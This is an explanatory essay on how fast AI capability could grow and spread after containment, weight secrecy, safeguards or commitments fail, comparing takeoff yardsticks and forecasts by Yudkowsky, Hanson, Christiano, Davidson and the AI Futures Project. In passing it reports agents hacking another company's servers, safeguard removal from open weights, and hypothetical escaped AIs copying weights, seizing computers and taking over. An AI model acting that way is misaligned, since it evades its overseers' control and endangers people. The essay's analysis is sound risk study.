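# How fast AI capability and deployment can spread after a safety barrier fails

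## Which barriers can fail, and what speed means in each case

A safety barrier is anything that limits what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do or who can use it. Some barriers are technical, such as the isolated computers on which a company tests a new model. Others are promises or laws. People who study AI risk disagree widely about how quickly a system could grow more capable, multiply, reach other users and change the physical world after a barrier fails. Some expect days and others decades. Part of the disagreement is about the technology, but a good part arises because writers use "fast" to mean different things.

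### Weights, compute and agents

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm works through huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

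Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, which means giving it a question or task and getting output back. "Compute" is the usual word for the hardware and operations used to train and run models. Running one copy takes far less compute than training did, so the chips that trained a model can then run a great many copies of it.

An agent is a model connected to software that gives it tools, such as memory, a web browser or control of a computer, so it can pursue a goal through many steps with little human oversight. An agent can act on other machines itself, while a model without tools can only produce output for someone else to use.

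Arguments about speed often use the term "overhang", which means unused potential that people or AI systems can draw on quickly once some limit goes away. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* gives the standard example, a hardware overhang, in which the world already has enough chips to run many powerful AI systems but nobody has yet written the software. As soon as one such system exists, many others probably will too.

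### Four barriers and what their failure releases

Four kinds of barrier matter here:

- containment, which keeps a running system inside an environment from which it cannot reach outside computers;
- secrecy of weights, which keeps the file out of other people's hands;
- safeguards in use, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans, which limit what users can get out of a model;
- commitments and rules that limit development, from a company's own safety policy to a law or treaty.

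When containment fails, the system's actions usually get out before the system itself does. The model can keep running on its developer's servers while the agent reads files or issues commands on someone else's. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) mentions one such case, in which OpenAI agents hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. The developer can then stop the agent by shutting down the model, although this doesn't undo what the agent has already done on other machines. If the agent has copied a set of weights to outside hardware, the failure is much worse, because the developer can no longer shut down every copy at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "loss of control" for the extreme case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

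Model weights stop being secret when someone steals them or the developer publishes them, and either way the loss of secrecy is permanent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a model's weights at any time but nobody can take them back. A company that hosts its model can restrict access, monitor its use and withdraw a bad version. It gives up all of these controls when it publishes the weights, and later corrections help only where other people choose to install them.

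How much this matters depends on who can use the file. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, are "effectively meaningless" because users can get round them. Tse and colleagues agree that users can remove the safeguards, and add that one person can do so and pass the altered version to many others. But they also note that running and modifying the largest models takes substantial compute and expertise, so the danger from the most capable ones lies mainly with well-resourced groups. This is compatible with Cappos's claim, which is about whether the safeguards hold, not how many people can exploit their failure. Theft adds further uncertainty, since a thief may keep the file private or it may spread to thousands of people.

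A failed safeguard on a hosted model releases only the help that a user obtained. The company can close the account and strengthen the filter, but it cannot take the help back. In September 2026, The National's *Quest for 'magic AI kill switch'* discussed a report by the AI company Anthropic that a weapons group in Yemen had used the company's model Claude to work on rocket software. David Reis of the AI security company Alice told the newspaper that once users take such work offline, platforms and investigators lose track of it.

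Commitments and rules restrict effort, such as using chips to train a larger model or having researchers work on a forbidden method. Most have little legal force. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such risk management as largely voluntary. A developer that breaks a commitment by training a model can stop the run at any time, but it keeps what it learned, and competitors that sped up in response may not slow down again.

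In this last case, progress after a pause in AI development may be faster than it would have been without one if chip factories keep working and data centres stockpile hardware. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* describes this problem, called overhang, but also points out that manufacturers would make fewer chips if data centres stopped buying them. That objection applies only to long pauses, because stockpiling would probably continue through a short one. Even in a long pause, engineers could keep improving chip designs without producing many chips. Safety researchers could also use the pause to make progress, so a commitment that eventually fails may still have had some value.

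### Four speeds

"How fast would it go?" can be a question about any of four things. The first is growth in capability, meaning how quickly the best systems get better at tasks. The second is growth in the number of running copies. The third is diffusion, the economists' term for the spread of a given capability to other companies, governments and individuals. The fourth is the effect on the economy and the physical world.

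Suppose somebody posts the weights of an advanced model online on a Monday, and by Friday four hundred groups in fifty countries have the file. The model is no more capable than before. The total number of running copies has also barely changed, because only thirty of the groups own enough chips to run it, and together they run nine thousand copies, compared with the original developer's two million. One group uses the model to design a better battery in two weeks, but then needs three years to build the factory. The speed of the spread therefore depends on what is measured, since access to the file spread within days but the new batteries will take years to reach production.

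The kind of speed that matters most depends on which barrier fails. A leak of weights speeds up diffusion at once, but affects the other three only as the new holders find hardware and uses. A developer that abandons a pledge to go slowly may make its systems far more capable within months without letting anyone outside the company use them. For an escaped agent, how soon it can copy itself or damage other computers is more urgent than whether it is becoming more capable. A user who has persuaded a hosted model to help with a project still has to carry it out, at a pace limited by materials and skill.

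Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, separates several of these quantities. He notes that an AI able to do half of all cognitive tasks would not replace the people who do them if there were only enough compute to run one copy. He also distinguishes "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff" and expects that either could be faster than the other. Regulation and caution might keep capable AI out of the economy for decades. Or delays to deployment might shrink as systems improve, so that the impact comes late but suddenly.

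The number of AI copies is a poor guide to output, in large part because output also depends on physical equipment. In the growth model behind Davidson's report, if the amount of machinery and the level of technology stay fixed, an unlimited supply of AI thinking raises gross domestic product (GDP) only about fourfold. Going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might then raise GDP by much less than a factor of two. These figures come from a model rather than from measurements.

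### Yardsticks of takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far more capable. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Matthew Barnett collected about a dozen meanings of the term, after finding that people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something different from what he had assumed. For instance, the economist Robin Hanson is considered a believer in slow takeoff because he rejects the idea that one project would outrun everyone else, but he has also argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in months.

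The oldest common measure of takeoff speed is wall-clock time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from when a system reaches roughly human level to when it becomes strongly superintelligent, meaning vastly more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined. He called takeoff fast if this takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The scale is easy to understand, but its start and end points are hard to identify. AI systems pass people at some tasks long before others, so there may be no single day when a system reaches "human level". Tobias Baumann, whose proposal Barnett also lists, would therefore rather track the share of economic activity that autonomous AI systems account for.

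Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that avoids the problem by looking only at the economy. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, against a recent rate of around 3%, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would mean faster world growth than any in living memory. Barnett adds a possibility he calls "no takeoff", in which world output never doubles within a year.

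Kokotajlo, working with the research group AI Impacts, checked estimates of past world output for cases that meet this test, where the economy doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times that number. There appear to be two. One doubling took place between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other, for which records are sparse, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be the first such break in about five thousand years.

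Davidson's main measure of speed is again based on capability. It is the time between when AI could readily take over 20% of all cognitive tasks and when it could readily take over 100%, with each task weighted by what people earned for doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that the necessary engineering and changes to working routines would be profitable, and that organisations could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough compute to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks, though AI need not have actually replaced them. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) gave even odds that this interval would last less than three years. Davidson concedes that nobody can straightforwardly measure these percentages today. GDP has faults as a measure, but official statistics exist for it.

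The three yardsticks start and stop at different events, so they can rate the same future differently. Suppose AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2030 and all of them at the start of 2038, and strong superintelligence follows nine months later. Davidson's interval is then eight years, well above his own middle estimate. On Bostrom's scale, the takeoff is moderate if 2038 counts as the arrival of human-level AI. Suppose also that laws and wary managers keep AI out of most work until the end of 2039, and that the world economy grows by 4% a year until then and doubles during 2040. Output rose by only 17% in the four years before 2040, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. If businesses had used AI earlier and output had grown by 20% a year from 2034 onwards, the economy would have doubled by 2038, and the same test would classify the takeoff as slow, even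 though AI capabilities had advanced on the same schedule.

The online essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes a related objection, that AI might improve gradually and still have no major effect on GDP until it was close to transforming everything. In his reply, Christiano assumed that human output stays at 100 units a year and that AI output adds to it and triples annually. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that jump, AI output was about 1, so the total had already grown from 101 to 200. A little growth in human output would have completed that doubling, so this barely counts as a slow takeoff. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the takeoff would be fast, because the one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only 12.5 units and the economy would have grown by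 only an eighth in the four years before.

Whether takeoff counts as fast or slow therefore depends on whether AI's contribution grows by more or less than about three times a year. Christiano thought that real economies would be somewhat slower than this sketch, partly because people and AI systems produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone, and partly because factories and computers take time to build. Even so, Christiano, the person most closely associated with "slow takeoff", raised his probability of a fast takeoff by his own test from 30% to between 40 and 50%, with nearly all of it on futures close to the boundary between fast and slow.

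Much of the confusion comes from using "slow" to mean "smooth". A discontinuity is an advance that achieves at once what would have taken many years on the earlier trend, and a takeoff without discontinuities can still be very quick. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Another essay, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, goes further. In a smooth takeoff, each generation of AI helps to build the next, so it may finish at an earlier date than a takeoff in which nobody seriously applies AI to AI research until near the end.

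Output has another weakness as a measure of danger. Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do, and Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objects to using GDP growth as a proxy for takeoff speed. This objection matters more after a barrier has failed. All three measures describe either the most advanced AI anywhere or the whole world economy, while a stolen or escaped system may be neither the most advanced nor visible in any statistic. Also, impact lags behind capability mostly because people take time to decide where to use AI. Davidson expects this lag if AI systems do what people want, but expects impact to overtake capability if they do not, because systems trying to seize power would not wait for permission.

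## The view that AI could leap ahead within days or months

The idea of a sudden leap is much older than modern AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought somebody would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later quoted this prediction in *The Coming Technological Singularity*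 (1993).

Good's argument implies that machines would pull ahead of people, but it doesn't establish how fast. If each machine took ten years to design the next, or if every improvement were much harder to find than the last, people would fall behind slowly. Anyone who expects a leap within months needs further reasons to think that each round of design would be short and its gains large.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

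Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued for this view in late 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Yudkowsky thought a system might go, in weeks or even hours, from building slightly better AI to being able to take over the world.

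One of his reasons comes from evolution. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet only humans build rockets. A modest change in design can therefore make an enormous difference to what a mind can do, and AI developers might make such a change without expecting it.

Software also has advantages that no brain has. Raising and educating a person takes more than twenty years, while a trained program can be duplicated in the time it takes to copy a file. A program that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person would do a year of human thinking in under four days.

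Yudkowsky put most weight on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. People have used tools to make better tools for thousands of years, but their brains have hardly changed. An AI that redesigns itself improves the intelligence that does the redesigning, and it doesn't have to wait for customers or suppliers between rounds. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his 2013 report for the research institute MIRI, he restated the question as one about returns, meaning how much extra thinking power a mind gains by using its thinking power to improve itself. He read human evolution as a sign that the returns are good, because natural selection kept producing cleverer hominids without needing ever longer periods to do it. But he presented this as an open problem and asked both sides to write down formal models that historical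 evidence could rule out.

Hanson replied with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to develop tools that improve one another and to keep them secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He said the person who had come closest to trying this was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing anybody. Hanson doubted that even a trip to the future would have helped Engelbart much, because a good tool needs not just a few key ideas but "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users.

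Hanson also wrote that the best competitor can pull further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and less far when firms need inputs from each other or can easily copy what others do. He thought farming and industry had produced far less dominant winners than the origin of life did, mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

Yudkowsky accepted the list and added recursivity. He said that recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Engelbart's mouse lets a programmer edit faster, but the programmer still does nearly all the thinking. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

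Engelbart's failure is good evidence that better tools are not enough while people do most of the work. It is weaker evidence about a system that could do all of the work. For such a system, Hanson's case depends on whether the small insights must come from outside it. Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning, the method behind today's models, advanced much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. He still expects a leap once systems are well above the mathematician John von Neumann's level, but is less sure what happens at lower levels.

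### The AI Futures Project's version

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, after leaving OpenAI in 2024. *Introducing AI 2027* presented its best-known work in April 2025, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within the single year 2027. The group replaced Good's one machine with a series of milestones, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines as follows:

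- An automated coder can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do all of the project's research, which makes its human researchers obsolete.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the project's best human researcher than that person is above the median one, by a factor of two.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
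- An artificial superintelligence is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the group's model, automated coders let a project set up experiments faster, but the project soon has more experiments than its chips can run. After that, most of the gain comes from "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI with better taste makes more progress with the same chips, and some of that progress produces an AI with even better taste. This loop speeds up if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

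The results from the December 2025 version of the model were inconclusive. Under the middle estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before if research taste were the only thing improving. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got shorter. Lifland himself estimated a 30% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year and a 60% chance in less than three years. Both figures were higher than the model's, partly because the model left out AI's possible contribution to making chips. Kokotajlo said he trusted the model less on the speed of takeoff than on when takeoff would begin.

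### How the forecasts moved

When the AI 2027 scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By November 2025, their medians had moved to 2030 and 2035. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects newspaper reports that the group had been confident such AI would arrive in 2027 and then backed away from that date.

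The group's December model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model did. The change came mostly from better modelling rather than new evidence. In the earlier model, the group had wrongly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder as it continues, and had left out the computing power that experiments use. With these and other changes, Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in 2030 and a superhuman AI researcher in 2031.

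By spring 2026, new models were completing longer coding tasks than the group had expected, so Kokotajlo brought forward his date for the automated coder to mid-2028, and Lifland brought his forward from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August they changed little, but they began to count the time it takes to train a new model with each set of improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in their forecasts. Kokotajlo then gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

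The sharpest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all, and that he was "scared, sad, and angry".

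An assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. They took it to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. A 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress is also much harder to achieve than the same increase in each employee's output, because faster employees still have to share the same chips.

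They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each added point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score | July or December 2027 |
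| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share much of their data, most of which comes from one company. The February date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. However, several of the methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so they may underestimate the pace of progress.

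In a reply to the new forecasts, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treats the METR findings as unsurprising, because AI companies had been describing the same thing for months. In another reply, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam objects that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, he writes, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. This is a serious objection to extrapolating from benchmarks, but it weakens the November update less, because that update rests mainly on the overall pace of progress at a company whose data Naam mostly doesn't use.

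The group's earlier scenario overestimated how quickly AI capabilities would advance, but apparently underestimated how much AI would help with research. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. By November, the group estimated that the research speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

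### What has to be true

The November forecasts are mostly about when the leap begins, but they also imply something about how long it lasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the superhuman researcher arrives during 2027, and a 45% chance that both it and the top-expert-dominating AI arrive that year. This implies a 75% chance that, if the first arrives in 2027, the second follows by the end of the year.

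AI could leap ahead within months only if each improvement produced enough further improvement to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, wrote in *My AI Opinions* (2026) that nobody knows how progress behaves when AI talent is plentiful and computing power is scarce, and that it might fizzle out or "go vertical".

The leap also requires that progress depend little on outside inputs. If it has to wait for new chip factories or for discoveries made elsewhere, even very clever AI researchers cannot speed it up much. Hanson made this point, and the AI Futures Project has a partial answer. A company running hundreds of thousands of automated researchers would have a large community of tool builders and users inside its own data centres and could generate many of the small insights there, though it would still need chips for the experiments.

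Yudkowsky's version of this view depends heavily on jumps in capability. The newer version, from the AI Futures Project, hardly depends on them, and its model has only smooth curves that become steep. But a leap within days probably requires a jump, because a loop that needs weeks or months of training in every round can't complete even one round in that time. To take off in days, a system would have to make itself much better without retraining or suddenly gain far more hardware.

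### What it would mean for a failed barrier

If this view is right, the date a barrier fails matters a great deal. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rivals when its AI begins to make research go ten times as fast. Three months later it has made thirty months of ordinary progress and its rivals have made three, so its lead has grown from three months of ordinary progress to thirty. Rivals that reach the same stage in the meantime would close some of the gap, but the company's small lead could already have become decisive.

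Theft could erase such a lead in a day. In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals an American company's weights and nearly catches up. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. The weights give the thief one system, which may be out of date within weeks, but a thief with the recipe and enough chips can start its own feedback loop.

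Safety tests would also go out of date quickly. At ten times the ordinary pace, a test from eight weeks ago would miss about a year and a half of ordinary progress. A system that escaped at that point might have abilities nobody had looked for, and other AI systems might have designed most of it. Good saw this difficulty too, and wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

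The two versions of the view differ about what happens after an AI escapes. In the AI Futures Project's account, the leap takes place in a company's data centres, and a copy that gets out leaves most of that hardware behind. The copy may be far more capable than anything people have dealt with, but it would improve slowly until it found more chips. Yudkowsky considered an AI that takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs. It would keep improving after its escape, and a second AI that escaped a month later might find no hardware left to take.

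## The view that growth will be fast but continuous

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already be transforming the economy and shifting military power. He expects many companies and governments to be exploiting such systems by the time the best one appears, so the last step will add only a little to what they can do. Yudkowsky's escaped AI, by contrast, can take over the world's computers because nothing else comes close to it in ability.

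The argument is partly economic. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could probably have made "absurd profits" by raising half as much to train an AI that could only transform it. Christiano also thinks the historical record supports continuous growth, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* likewise gives a low base rate for large technological jumps.

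He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. He expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, and expects AI to overtake human researchers when it contributes about as much as they do. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their debate about the essay, Christiano sketched a scenario in which AI doubles the speed of AI research, doubles it again six months later, and doubles it again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, his "slow" takeoff could be over within a year of the first doubling.

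### Chimpanzees, missing ingredients and thresholds

Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a leap in AI capability. He replies that evolution selected for surviving offspring, not skill with technology, and that the ability to do science came as a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage, so he expects an AI at the chimpanzee's level to be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

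Yudkowsky answers that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for. He argues that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain was enough to produce human intelligence, so AI developers may come across a similar one before weaker systems have had time to change the economy.

Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that animals could easily have evolved culture if evolution had selected for it, which Ngo thinks is about 50% likely. Culture may become useful quite abruptly as copying improves. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners before somebody gets it wrong, but at 95% it passes through about twenty. The second claim is that developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement. Ngo puts the probability of this at only 30%, because developers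 may spend years pursuing the wrong approaches while unused hardware accumulates.

One commenter on the essay compares evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it very quickly. The student's sudden progress shows little about people who study algebra from the start. The comparison seems right, and it limits what we can infer from chimpanzees, but it doesn't address Ngo's worry about developers who overlook something important. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

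Such an oversight would be an example of a missing ingredient, a single insight that turns weak AI into strong AI. Christiano replied that this pattern is uncommon in the history of technology and that AI applications have depended relatively little on key insights. Yudkowsky's counterexamples include fission weapons and AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which did far better than specialists expected. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests long-term memory and continuous learning as possible missing ingredients today. Christiano generally answers that developers who know an ability is valuable will accept a slow, expensive or crude version of it early on.

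Self-improvement could also have a threshold above which it sustains itself. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction dies out, and if the factor is 1.001, it grows. Although the two piles have nearly the same design, after 10,000 generations the first has about 1/22,000 of its original number of neutrons and the second has about 22,000 times its original number.

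The example shows that small changes in design can have large effects. But the second pile takes almost 700 generations to double its neutrons. In a reactor this happens in moments, because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If one round of AI improvement took a month, doubling at the same rate per round would take 58 years. Crossing the threshold causes a leap only if the rounds are very short or the factor soon rises well above one.

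### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson quantified the continuous view in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. His model measures AI systems by "effective compute", the number of operations used in training, adjusted for how good the algorithms are. Effective compute grows when developers spend more on training, when each dollar buys more computation, or when better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations.

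Davidson's central estimate in 2023 was that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. Training one able to do 20% of them would take about one ten-thousandth as many, and the model interpolates between the two. In the model, investors fund larger training runs and more research as AI becomes more impressive. Each rise in effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, including those in chip design and AI research. This speeds up hardware and software progress and increases the economic output that funds investment, so AI can do the next share of tasks sooner.

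Davidson estimated that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make the research about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times as fast. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and might grow a hundredfold. The 10,000-fold gap would take nearly six years to cross at fivefold growth a year and two years at hundredfold growth.

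Astral Codex Ten quotes a rough calculation of how fast AI software could improve once AI reaches human level. Suppose 20,000 good researchers double the software's efficiency every two years, so that each doubling takes 40,000 years of work. If doublings are a hundred times harder by the time AI reaches human level, each will require 4 million years of work. But the chips that trained such an AI could run about 100 million copies of it on a tenth of their capacity. Those copies would finish the next doubling in about two weeks, which the original calculation rounds to a month.

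Simple division assumes that 100 million workers never duplicate each other's efforts or wait for equipment. Davidson's model penalises both, the second with a standard formula from economics. In a simplified version that gives thinking (L) and equipment (K) equal weight, and uses the degree of bottleneck he chose, the formula is:

output = 4 / (1/√L + 1/√K)²

With L and K both at 1, output is 1. Multiplying the amount of thinking by 100 with the same equipment raises output to 3.3, and unlimited thinking raises it only to 4. Growth can still explode in the full model, because equipment and technology improve too. According to Astral Codex Ten, making the penalty for parallel work or the bottleneck extreme can prevent the explosion, though such settings don't seem to match what economists observe elsewhere. The model's "conservative" preset also prevents it.

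Davidson gave these odds in 2023, on the assumption that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100:

| Passage from 20% to 100% | Under 3 months | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks in the whole economy | 10% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Tasks in AI research only | not given | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Whole economy, if full automation needs only about 10^31 operations | not given | 40% | 70% | 90% |

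A long takeoff is possible mostly because AI might automate the first 20% of cognitive tasks with methods that don't lead to automating the rest. Davidson notes that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, most of them in farming, without coming close to machines that could do everything.

These odds are now out of date. In the model's middle scenario, investors recognized AI's importance around 2034, and AI took over much of AI and chip research around 2040. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten already considered the 2034 date far too late. Davidson thought AI able to do all cognitive tasks was unlikely before 2030. If such AI needs less compute than he guessed, as an earlier arrival would suggest, the last row of the table is a better guide to his model than the first.

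### How a smooth curve can bring sudden change

Ajeya Cotra, whose work on training requirements Davidson built on, explains in Planned Obsolescence why a smooth takeoff may not feel smooth. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and other physical technology. She asks how many years of progress at the old human pace these fields would make in each calendar year.

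On the "fast" view, physical output rises little at first, because the explosion is in software. Some months later, vastly superhuman AI produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. The AI's cognitive abilities grow rapidly but smoothly throughout. On the "slow" view, AI cannot improve itself so quickly until robots also build the chips and the factories. Physical technology therefore speeds up earlier and more gradually, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect neither scenario and think automated science would speed up research only modestly.

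Decisions about deployment can have the same effect. Suppose a company's AI gets 20% better at designing robots every month, but the company uses all its chips for AI research. For a year, outsiders see no new robots. When the company turns to robotics, its AI is almost nine times as good as it was at the start. Davidson thinks companies may well hold their best systems back until the gains from AI research run out, and then deploy superhuman AI very quickly.

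### Christiano's warnings of November 2026

In 2023, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that he gave very powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. He later ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he does not speak for the foundation.

His tone had changed completely by November 2026, when he gave three public lectures in Toronto, which appear in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful one within six to twelve months. By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip"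 if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he stressed that no model or set of past cases supports an exact figure.

Christiano was more specific about speed in another interview with Patel. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He said that progress had been much faster than he expected, and that one of two recent developments that had changed his mind further was AI's performance in mathematics and computer science. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he asked what would happen if AI did the same in machine learning. He conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more compute, but it also attracts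 far more investment.

The other was METR's finding on Anthropic, which he took to mean that AI progress had roughly doubled in pace within 6 to 12 months, even after allowing for limited compute and ideas that are harder to find. This evidence is weaker than he would like. Mother Jones points out that Anthropic redacted the most important data and that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. Cotra also warned about AI progress that month, but she works at METR and is married to Christiano, so her opinion is hardly independent. Mowshowitz thinks the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 is somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

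Christiano's account of the mechanism has barely changed between his earlier view and his warnings. In 2021 he thought that once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three months. If he now believes the first doubling has happened, that sketch implies a substantial chance of superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz finds that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016.

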